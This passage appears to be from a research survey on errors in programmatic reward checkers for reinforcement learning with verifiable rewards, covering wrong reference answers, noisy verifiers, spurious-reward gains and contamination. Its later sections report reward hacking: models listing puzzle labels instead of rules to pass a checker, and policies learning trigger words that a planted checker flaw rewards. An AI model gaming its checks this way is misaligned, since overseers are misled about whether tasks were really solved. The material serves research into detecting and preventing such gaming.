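Most checker errors aren't hacks. Someone stores the wrong reference answer, or the program can't read a fraction, and the policy gets the wrong reward without having found a trick it could repeat. Gupta and Joshi trace such errors to three places: the reference answer, the step that extracts the policy's answer from its response, and the checker with its tests. (They add a fourth, access that lets the policy alter the checker, but that needs some action by the policy.)

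### Where the errors enter

Data sets can contain many wrong reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for training models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 372 (62%). A reference can also be incomplete. If a question asks for a number whose square is 9 and the training set stores only 3, the policy gets no reward for answering −3.

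A checker has to extract the answer from a response before comparing that answer with the reference. Gupta and Joshi note that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

The comparison itself then goes wrong when the policy writes a correct answer in a form the checker doesn't recognize. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured this without needing anyone to grade answers. Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. A checker that rejects such a rewrite has made a provable mistake. Four common configurations gave these results:

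| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison descended from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Chain of text, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default mode for typeset formulas | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression mode | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

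The last two rows are settings of one library, published by Hugging Face, and they give different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. The chain in the second row never rejected an equivalent answer that it could process, but it crashed or timed out on the other 12.7%. If the training software counts a missing verdict as a failure, the policy loses the same reward as it would for a rejection. This chain also accepts 20,101 for 20,100, because its tolerance of one part in ten thousand is about twice the gap between those numbers.

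The 53.8% doesn't mean that nearly half of all correct answers go unrewarded in training, because Xin ran no training and a policy doesn't write every kind of rewrite equally often. Xin also scored each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the four rows cover somewhat different sets of answers. The cause of the failures should worry developers, because stripping a trailing full stop is easy and the default mode of a standard library apparently doesn't do it reliably.

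In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 mathematics questions four times each, and marked the answers with the checker from Cui and colleagues' PRIME. The checker rejected 226,000 of the answers that gave a boxed result. Two language models re-marked these and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of those 87,000 and found one that the models had wrongly accepted. Ordinary words in the answer or the reference caused most of the checker's wrong rejections. Formatting was the second most common cause, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

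Xin calls this figure a false-negative rate, but it is the share of rejections that were mistaken. Suppose a checker accepts 74 of 100 answers, all of them correct, and rejects 26, of which 10 are correct. Then 38.5% of its rejections (10 of 26) are mistakes, but its false-negative rate is only 11.9%, because it rejected 10 of the 84 correct answers.

Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while tests usually err by accepting wrong solutions, because they cover too few inputs. But which error tests make depends on who wrote them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a language model wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

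### The factor J

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the verifier as a source of random mistakes. It accepts a wrong answer with probability FP (the false-positive rate) and rejects a correct one with probability FN (the false-negative rate), whatever the question and whatever the wording. A correct answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong answer earns FP. The difference between them is

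J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN.

Whatever correct and wrong answers earn in common cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so J is what remains to learn from. A perfect verifier has J = 1. Gupta and Joshi give error rates on the MATH-500 benchmark, measured by Cai and colleagues, for a checker and for a language-model verifier:

| Verifier | FP | FN | Average reward, correct answer | Average reward, wrong answer | J |
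|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0 | 0.896 |
| Language-model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.502 |

In an idealized analysis that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy learns at a speed proportional to J, so it would need about 1.1 times as many steps with this checker as with a perfect one, and about twice as many with this language-model verifier. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes these numbers slightly. In a large group where three-eighths of the answers are correct, the gap in normalized reward between correct and wrong answers is 0.92 times what a perfect checker would give with this checker, and 0.49 times with the language-model verifier.

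Random mistakes slow learning instead of misdirecting it because they favour no particular answer. One step may reward one wrong answer and the next a different one. Over many steps these effects largely cancel, while correct answers still earn more on average as long as J is above zero. If the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the correct ones, J is zero and its verdicts carry no information. If J is below zero, training favours wrong answers.

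Experiments fit this picture reasonably well. In one that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, it learned nothing. But Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress. The kind of error also matters when J is the same. In a coding experiment with J at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean reward.

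Slower learning can also leave the final model worse, because developers stop training at some point. Xu and colleagues observed the delay directly by having language models re-mark the answers their policy produced during training. Early in the run, the checker rejected every answer to half of the questions, while the language models rejected every answer to only 35%. The policy learns nothing from a question when all its answers are rejected, so false negatives were wasting about 15% of the questions, mostly hard ones from which it had the most to learn.

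### Why a wrong reference rarely teaches the wrong answer

In practice, a wrong reference answer mostly wastes the question, though it seems like the worst kind of error because the checker then rejects the correct answer every time.

Suppose the answer in the earlier example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 200, is stored by mistake as 20,200. The policy's wrong answers will vary, for example 20,000, 19,900 or 20,099, and each correctly gets 0. The correct answer, 20,100, also gets 0. If none of the eight answers in the group is 20,200, all eight fail and the policy learns nothing. The policy could learn the wrong answer only if it made the same mistake and wrote 20,200 itself.

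Computing J for a single question gives the same result. When the reference is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer, so FN is 1 and J equals −FP. If the policy almost never gives the same wrong answer as the reference, FP is close to zero and so is J.

Gupta and Joshi report on a method that uses no reference answers and treats the policy's own most common answer as correct. At the start of training, only 37% of these labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers seldom matched a wrong label.

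Rare hits still affect training strongly, because GRPO gives a lone passing answer the largest advantage. Yu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that this is backwards when the labels come from a vote, since a label that few answers match is probably wrong. When they gave every passing answer the same fixed advantage instead, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH. Rare hits may also explain the worst result in Zhu and Kang's paper, where replacing every reference with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 left the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the model it started from. Zhu and Kang don't test that explanation, and no real data set consists entirely of random references.

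### Labels drawn from the model's own mistakes

The protection disappears when the policy already tends to make the mistake in the reference answer. Zhu and Kang tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on references taken from its own wrong answers.

They began with an existing set of supposedly wrong reference answers. In a first sample of 20, 8 were correct, either because the question had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. So they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question, compared the reference answers with these lists using both a checker and another language model, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the reference answers and left 12,769 questions whose reference answers were almost certainly wrong.

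Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The loss grew steadily between those two levels, and every amount of noise lowered accuracy. The policy trained entirely on wrong references received 149% more reward than the one trained on correct references, because it was rewarded for answers it already gave. Its responses became shorter. When Zhu and Kang gave it several attempts at each question, it solved fewer questions than the untrained model.

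In the example of the sum, suppose that two of the eight answers are 20,100, three are 20200, and the other three are scattered. With 20200 as the reference, both correct answers fail and half of the six wrong ones pass, so J for this question is −0.5. Each 20200 gets an advantage of +1.29 and each 20,100 gets −0.77, so training reinforces the wrong answer.

The effect is as large as it could be when the same model writes the labels and is trained on them. Labels from a different model would presumably match the policy's mistakes less often. But a developer who has one model write the reference answers for a related model is close to this situation, and for some kinds of data that is the cheapest way to get them.

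Human errors can do harm as well. Zhu and Kang trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the 600 BIRD examples, once with the original references and once with the corrected ones. Using the corrected references raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points on a separately corrected test. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from correct queries going unrewarded and how much from the policies reproducing wrong ones. With 62% of the references wrong, the missing rewards alone could have lowered accuracy a great deal, since little usable training data was left.

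### Training on leaky tests

Weak tests are a different case because they give undeserved rewards. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, published in July, Zhang (2026) measured how those rewards affect a policy. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypotheses, number of runs and success criterion before seeing any results.

The training problems came from MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project added roughly a hundred generated tests per exercise. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter code model wrote programs, and 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. Zhang trained this model on 250 exercises for 400 steps, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the additional ones, keeping everything else the same. Zhang then used the additional tests to grade all the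 policies on 292 new problems.

The policies trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training but scored only 0.20 points lower than the others on the new problems. The upper 95% confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. So the weak tests inflated the training reward but had almost no measurable effect on skill.

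The probable reason is that there was no trick to learn, because the weak tests let through ordinary bugs that the model already produced before training. Zhang looked closely at the exercise with the most false positives, and all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. When a correct program and a buggy one in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favor the bug. Only buggy programs passed in about 12% of the groups with any pass. The share of rewards going to false positives stayed flat for 400 steps. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth, though a modest rise in one of them could have gone unnoticed.

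Zhang also read all 2,821 rewarded false positives and found that only 47.6% were actually wrong programs. Most of the others came from faults in the additional tests or in how the comparison was set up, such as test inputs that the exercise didn't allow. So the stricter tests used to expose the weak ones were also wrong fairly often.

The result is reassuring only within the range tested. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training improved them by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP exercises and by even less on the rest of the new problems. A loss of 0.75 points would not be trivial next to gains that small. Zhang claims nothing about larger models or longer runs, where a policy might be better at finding bugs that earn reward.

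### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Gupta and Joshi attribute the apparent contradiction between the titles of two 2026 papers to the kind of noise each studied. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye mainly reversed verdicts at random, affecting up to 15% of groups, and the best policy stayed within 2 points of one trained on clean verdicts. Zhu and Kang, whose title calls noisy data destructive, studied wrong reference answers. Random reversals average out, but a wrong reference stays wrong at every step and matches the answers the policy already tends to give, so its effect accumulates.

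The main finding of Gupta and Joshi's synthesis of 58 studies is that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly delay learning, and errors tied to particular questions gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect. Only false positives that a policy can learn to trigger regularly stop its progress or make its accuracy collapse.

The reconciliation is convincing, but the "good enough" results assume random errors, and real checkers make systematic ones. A program that can't read "20,100" with a comma rejects it every time. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which the errors on eight answers to the same question were correlated (0.53 on a scale where 0 means independent), although the shared difficulty of the question may explain part of that. In many of these cases the policy can adapt. If it sometimes writes 20100 without the comma, training makes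 that form more common, and the false negative disappears. In one experiment, policies learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. They were still solving the problems, though nobody had wanted them to switch languages. A policy can't adapt in this way to a missing or wrong reference, because no way of writing the correct answer will pass.

The evidence behind the synthesis is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Llama collapsed at a noise level that Qwen tolerated, which suggests that the results depend on the model.

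### Remedies

Cai and colleagues try to correct the errors with arithmetic. If the error rates are known, each verdict r can be replaced by

(r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN).

With the language-model verifier in the table above, a pass becomes (1 − 0.336) / 0.502 = +1.32 and a failure becomes −0.336 / 0.502 = −0.67. Correct answers, which pass 83.8% of the time, then average 1, and wrong answers, which pass 33.6% of the time, average 0. The correction has to be applied after GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel any fixed rescaling of the two verdicts. A second version needs only the false-negative rate, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training by sending a sample of rejected answers to a small language model.

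Gupta and Joshi put the gain from these corrections at 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. The corrections assume one error rate for all questions, which doesn't hold when references are wrong. When Zhu and Kang made half of the references wrong, the version based on false negatives failed even though they supplied the true rates, and so did four other improved training algorithms. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO with correct references.

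Somebody has to recheck the data for wrong references, but not necessarily all of it. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise before training, compared the results of the two sets of tests, and could predict quite accurately which exercises would later reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

False negatives can be reduced with less compute by having a second verifier review only the checker's rejections, as Huang and colleagues tested. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to do this. It added about 6% to the training time and raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for one policy and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the improvement came from a benchmark they had built from answers that are hard to check, where the first policy gained 10 points. On two of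 the standard benchmarks, one policy or the other did slightly worse. They had also picked training questions on which the checker was known to reject correct answers, so an ordinary training set would probably show a smaller gain.

Such a verifier lowers FN but raises FP, so it raises J only if the share of correct answers it recovers is larger than the share of wrong answers it lets through. If the language-model verifier from the MATH-500 table had the same error rates on rejected answers as on all answers, using it to review the checker's rejections would cut FN from 10.4% to about 1.7% but raise FP from 0 to 33.6%, lowering J from 0.896 to about 0.65. Xu and colleagues' small model evidently did better, since it improved the policies, but Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-positive rate is unreported.

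## Why can random or wrong rewards still raise test scores?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A policy should learn nothing from random rewards, because they carry no information about which answers are correct. Random errors in an otherwise correct reward mostly slow learning down, but here there was no correct reward to learn from.

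### Training on coin tosses

The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model tuned for mathematics, which solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 questions before training. The researchers ran GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 answers per question and no penalty on drift. They changed only the rule for giving an answer a reward of 1:

| Reward | An answer gets 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the reference answer | 29.1 |
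| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it has something in the answer box | 13.8 |

A reward that carries little or no information about correctness is usually called a spurious reward. Randomly rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers eventually gave gains similar to rewarding half of them, though at different speeds. Rewarding no answers left the model unchanged, because every advantage was then zero.

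GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so when rewards are random, about half of the answers get a negative advantage. Those answers are correct as often as the rewarded ones, so scores don't rise because most of the rewarded answers are correct.

The gains were much smaller on newer questions. On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points and random rewards added 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the training data for all the study's models had been collected, correct rewards kept a clear lead, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. That exam has 30 questions, so 4.5 points is between one and two questions.

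The gains from spurious rewards also depended on the model. Ai2's OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards and improved significantly only with correct ones, while Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse. Even Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models did not clearly improve with random rewards, though they did with every other kind. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which a general-purpose Qwen model learned nothing once half of its questions had reversed rewards.

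Random rewards also differ from random reference answers, which left Zhu and Kang's policy worse than it started. Random rewards favour no particular answer, whereas a response rewarded for matching a random reference is almost always wrong.

### Does the training algorithm amplify old habits?

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts from the limit GRPO puts on each update. Training software usually updates the policy several times on the same batch of answers. It tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 in these experiments. Above 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token's probability up, though a negative one still pushes it down. Below 0.8, only the upward push remains.

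While a token's probability stays between the limits, random rewards push it up and down equally on average. Beyond either limit, only the pushes back towards its old probability remain. A common token with an old probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, so nothing holds it down. A rare token with an old probability of 0.02 is pushed back once it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues infer that training on random rewards concentrates the policy on whatever it already tended to write.

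Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and then predicted the code's output without running it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for answers in plain language. After training on random rewards, 95.6% of answers contained code. If each style had kept its accuracy, this shift toward code would by itself have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59%, roughly half of the observed gain.

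In other models, the effect of these rewards depends heavily on the habit of writing code. One version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its answers and got 21.0% of those right, compared with 40.0% of its answers without code. Format and incorrect rewards made this model worse. When the researchers also refused to reward any answer containing Python, the same two rewards improved it by 8.9 and 5.5 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, refusing to reward code eliminated the gain from the format reward, but incorrect rewards still produced their full gain on MATH-500. So code can't fully explain the gains, at least for incorrect rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer and so reward mostly sound reasoning. Some labels meant to be wrong may actually be right, as some were in the similar set that Zhu and Kang had to clean.

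To test the clipping explanation directly, the researchers removed the limit in two ways. In some runs they switched it off in the code, and in others they changed the batch sizes so that each batch of answers got only one update and the limit never applied. Random rewards raised scores by about 21 points with the limit, but gave no reliable gain in 650 steps without it. However, the batch-size runs also made one-eighth as many updates, and the runs with the limit switched off were erratic, with some still reaching high scores. The experiment shows that the limit makes the gain more dependable, but not whether it causes the gain.

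Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that the upper limit explains these gains. They derive a bound on its effect and conclude that the limit provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. In their analysis, it makes the policy's answers less varied, but they find that less variety isn't enough by itself to raise accuracy. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in their 2025 version, and their 2026 revision offers the limit as the explanation.

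### Had the model seen the test?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen MATH-500 in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these unfinished questions correctly, which is hard to explain unless it had seen them before, since the missing part often contains what the question asks.

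They then repeated the test on newer questions. On a May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, both models completed 0.0% of the questions, and Qwen's accuracy on the unfinished questions fell to 2.0%. Qwen completed 20% of the AIME 2024 questions and none from AIME 2025, the same two exams on which the spurious gains had shrunk.

The strongest evidence comes from questions that nobody could have memorized. Wu and colleagues had a program generate arithmetic expressions at random, with 5 or 10 steps and answers running to many decimal places. Exact matches were too rare to train on, so they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with

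r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

where a is the policy's answer and b the correct one (a tiny constant added to |b| prevents division by zero). An answer that is off by 0.1 when the true value is 100 gets about 0.95. Under this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and ended up above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable training with small gains that faded as the expressions got longer, and a reward that favoured wrong answers quickly ruined the policy.

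This is good evidence that the spurious gains don't carry over to fresh problems of that kind. It is weaker evidence that leakage caused the gains, because long decimal arithmetic is also a different kind of task from competition mathematics, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

A second confound is the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template, the fixed wrapping that marks off a user's message, badly lowers the untrained Qwen model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template. Shao and colleagues also found that scores depend heavily on the prompt. Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Their follow-up post,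 *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points. That is nearly as much as the 21.4-point gain from random rewards, which makes the latter less surprising.

Habit and leakage are also hard to separate, because the model may have picked up the habit from leaked solutions. When Qwen completed unfinished questions, its answers included tidy reasoning and valid Python, which suggests it had read worked solutions. But Shao and colleagues found that it still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it couldn't have done by recalling the old answers. It stopped using code when they retold the question as a different story.

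*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers, which it describes as switching the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Questions the model got right because it started writing code would also count, so this criterion assumes part of what the study sets out to explain.

### Dormant ability in the starting model

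Leakage doesn't easily explain gains in models that hadn't memorized the test. Chen and colleagues report that random rewards improved Llama models and QwQ, another Alibaba family, as well as Qwen-Math. They attribute these gains to the strength of the starting model. Random rewards do harm when they reinforce wrong answers at the expense of right ones, and a model that is usually right gives them fewer chances to do so. If 90% of the answers in a group are correct, for example, there are few wrong ones to reinforce. This better explains why random rewards don't damage a strong model than why they raise its score by 20 points. Chen and colleagues also cite a group led by Oertell, which found no consistent improvement from random rewards, and sometimes a decline, and attributed the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation.

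The match between model and task also seems to matter. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two of the tasks tested. The model almost never wrote code before or after training, so some other habit must have produced those gains.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the model's strength from the quality of its answers. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training on web text and one from slightly later, after it had begun a stage with more task-focused data. They trained each version 16 times on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. With answers written by the earlier version, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5. If the quality of the rewarded answers were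 what mattered, the two versions should have gained about the same from each set of answers.

The test problems were synthetic, so the model couldn't have memorized them individually, though the later stage of training may have made their form familiar. Mao and colleagues conclude that leakage can't be the full explanation. Wu and colleagues found no reliable gains on random arithmetic, but the two results are compatible if the model could solve school-level word problems but not ten-step decimal calculations.

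Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the instruction was random too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither prompt contained a problem to solve, so the improvement must have come from practising a way of answering that the instruction brought out.

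Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure how much ability a model has but doesn't use. They define a model's reachability as the highest average score that an allowed kind of training can get out of it within a fixed budget. They find three stages in OLMo's training history. At first, even correct rewards barely help. Later, correct rewards help and random ones do little. Finally, some runs with random rewards also reach high accuracy. A model's stage can't be determined from its current score, since two versions that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

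The best runs' scores should be interpreted with some caution. Mao and colleagues prove that a random reward gives the policy no information about correctness, but picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses the correct answers. The later OLMo version's best run reached 80.0%, while its average gain on the same data was only 4.5 points. The averages are better evidence, and they still favour the later version.

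### What evidence for verifiable rewards needs

A rising score under RLVR doesn't show that the checker's information caused the rise. Correct verdicts raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by only 7.7 points more than random verdicts did, about a quarter of the total gain with correct verdicts. This difference probably understates the checker's effect, because correct rewards changed the model differently than random ones did. With correct rewards, its use of code rose at first and then fell as its plain-language reasoning became more accurate, which looks like learning. Correct rewards also kept their advantage on the newer exam and on random arithmetic.

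Even when rewards are correct, training may mostly bring out ability the model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models could already produce valid solutions before RLVR if sampled enough times, and that RLVR made correct answers much more frequent. A checker helps by picking out which of the model's habits are worth keeping. Random rewards can't do this, so they can only help when the model's strongest habit happens to be a good one.

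To attribute a score gain to the checker, a study therefore needs a control run with random rewards, as the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends. It should measure the starting score with a prompt that suits the untrained model, and it should repeat both kinds of run because random-reward results vary so much. It also needs several model families and test questions newer than all of them. Published studies often don't meet these requirements. According to Shao and colleagues, many recent RLVR methods have shown gains mainly or only on Qwen models, the family in which spurious rewards have worked best. When they tested other families with two recent methods that need few or no correct labels, the gains mostly disappeared.

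The experiments don't cover large training runs. Shao and colleagues limit their claim about latent ability to the amount of compute that open-source projects use, and their runs lasted 300 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Nobody has published a random-reward control for a run of that size.

The random-reward results also don't show that a policy gamed a checker. Random rewards don't depend on what the policy writes, so there is no checker to game and the average reward stays at one half. Test scores rose while the reward stayed flat, which is the reverse of reward hacking, so the claim that checkers can't be gamed has to be tested in other experiments.

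## Do models learn to exploit programmatic checkers?

To test whether policies exploit checkers, researchers need a checker that misses some flaws and, as in the reward-model experiments, a more trustworthy score for the same answers.

### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles about toy trains. Each puzzle lists facts about some trains, such as the colours of their cars, and states which go east and which go west. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so a checker can't compare its text with a reference answer. The usual checker instead applies the model's output to the listed trains and passes it if every direction is right.

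Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. An output that says only "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" passes the usual check without giving a rule. Helff and colleagues catch this by changing the names in the puzzle, so that train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, and checking the output again. A rule that trains with red cars go east still passes, but the list fails because it mentions trains that no longer exist. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes the usual check and fails after the renaming.

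They ran each model once on 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 84 | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 3% |
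| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |

(The counts by difficulty for GPT-5-mini at high effort add up to 83, not 84.) GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 failed nearly all the hardest puzzles and still never listed the labels, so not every model takes shortcuts when it is stuck. With more effort, GPT-5-mini found more rules and more shortcuts. On the hardest puzzles, it went from about 20 real solutions and no shortcuts at low effort to about 110 real solutions and 59 shortcuts at high effort.

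Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR, but the table can't establish that. OpenAI doesn't publish its training recipes, so the researchers had to presume which of its models were trained with RLVR. Those models also differ from the older ones in many other ways. Ai2's recipes are public, and its OLMo-3 32B, which was trained with RLVR, took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13.

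Their training experiment is better evidence of the cause. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles twice, for about 500 steps each, and changed only the checker. With the usual checker as the reward, the scores before and after renaming rose together until about step 250. Then the score after renaming levelled off while the score before renaming kept rising, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the reward came from the check with new names, the gap stayed near zero.

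For that checker, this refutes the middle version of the argument, because the policy found a trick that worked on many puzzles. The evidence comes from one run per checker, with one small model and one kind of puzzle. The remedy worked, but it depends on the puzzle containing arbitrary names that can be changed, and a sum has none.

### When a policy picks up a false positive

The weak tests in Zhang's experiment also let wrong answers through, but the policies did not learn to exploit them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an exact checker to investigate why policies exploit some checker errors and not others. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo model with 7 billion on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with the error-free checker raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

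One planted error made the checker pass any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report that when the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, but its accuracy levelled off too early and finished at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. With the exact checker, final accuracy was 85.6%.

The difference lies in the behaviour that comes with each word. The policy didn't just insert "python" into an otherwise normal answer. It began to write text that looked like code, followed by an invented output with an arbitrary number in it. (In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, writing code went with better answers.)

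Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage. They take the sampled answers that contain the trigger, work out the advantage each would have earned from the exact checker, and average them:

C(trigger) = average of A*(answer) over the answers that contain the trigger.

In a group of eight with three correct answers, a correct answer has an advantage of +1.29 and a wrong one −0.77. If the trigger appears in one correct and one wrong answer, C is +0.26. If it appears in two wrong answers, C is −0.77. They then repeated the training with many different three-token phrases as triggers, and the result depended on C and on how common the phrase was at the start:

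| | Trigger goes with correct answers | Trigger goes with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Accuracy levels off below the clean run | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare at the start | Trigger spreads along with correct answers; accuracy levels off | Trigger dies out; little effect |

A false positive does most harm when the policy already triggers it often and the triggering behaviour is bad for the task. "Rare" is relative here, because Gupta and Joshi chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about a trick that turns up once in ten thousand attempts. The checker must also reward the trigger reliably for the policy to exploit it. They report that the policy did not exploit a version that rewarded the trigger only half the time.

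Another planted error made the checker accept answers close to the right one. The sum above comes to 79.637, and with a tolerance of 10% the checker accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By step 50 nearly every answer passed, so the policy had little left to learn from and its accuracy stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by keeping only the part above or only the part below the true answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but did more damage, especially to OLMo, probably because it pushed the policy towards guessing consistently too high or too low. A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how its errors will affect training.

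As a remedy, they replaced the faulty checker with the exact one on some of the steps. Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough for most of the runs that had levelled off to recover, while the collapsing runs needed it on one step in two. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to reason correctly alongside it. This remedy is for cases where developers have an exact checker that they can run on some steps but not all.

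### Checkers that accept too readily

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares an exact verifier with damaged ones and shows how a policy exploits a checker that gives too much credit for explanations. The task uses rules that allow or block a request, such as a software agent's request to use a tool. Each decision depends on ten features of the request. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features settle each decision. The policy had to give the decision and cite the features behind it. The exact verifier's reward rose when the policy cited the right features and fell when it added irrelevant ones.

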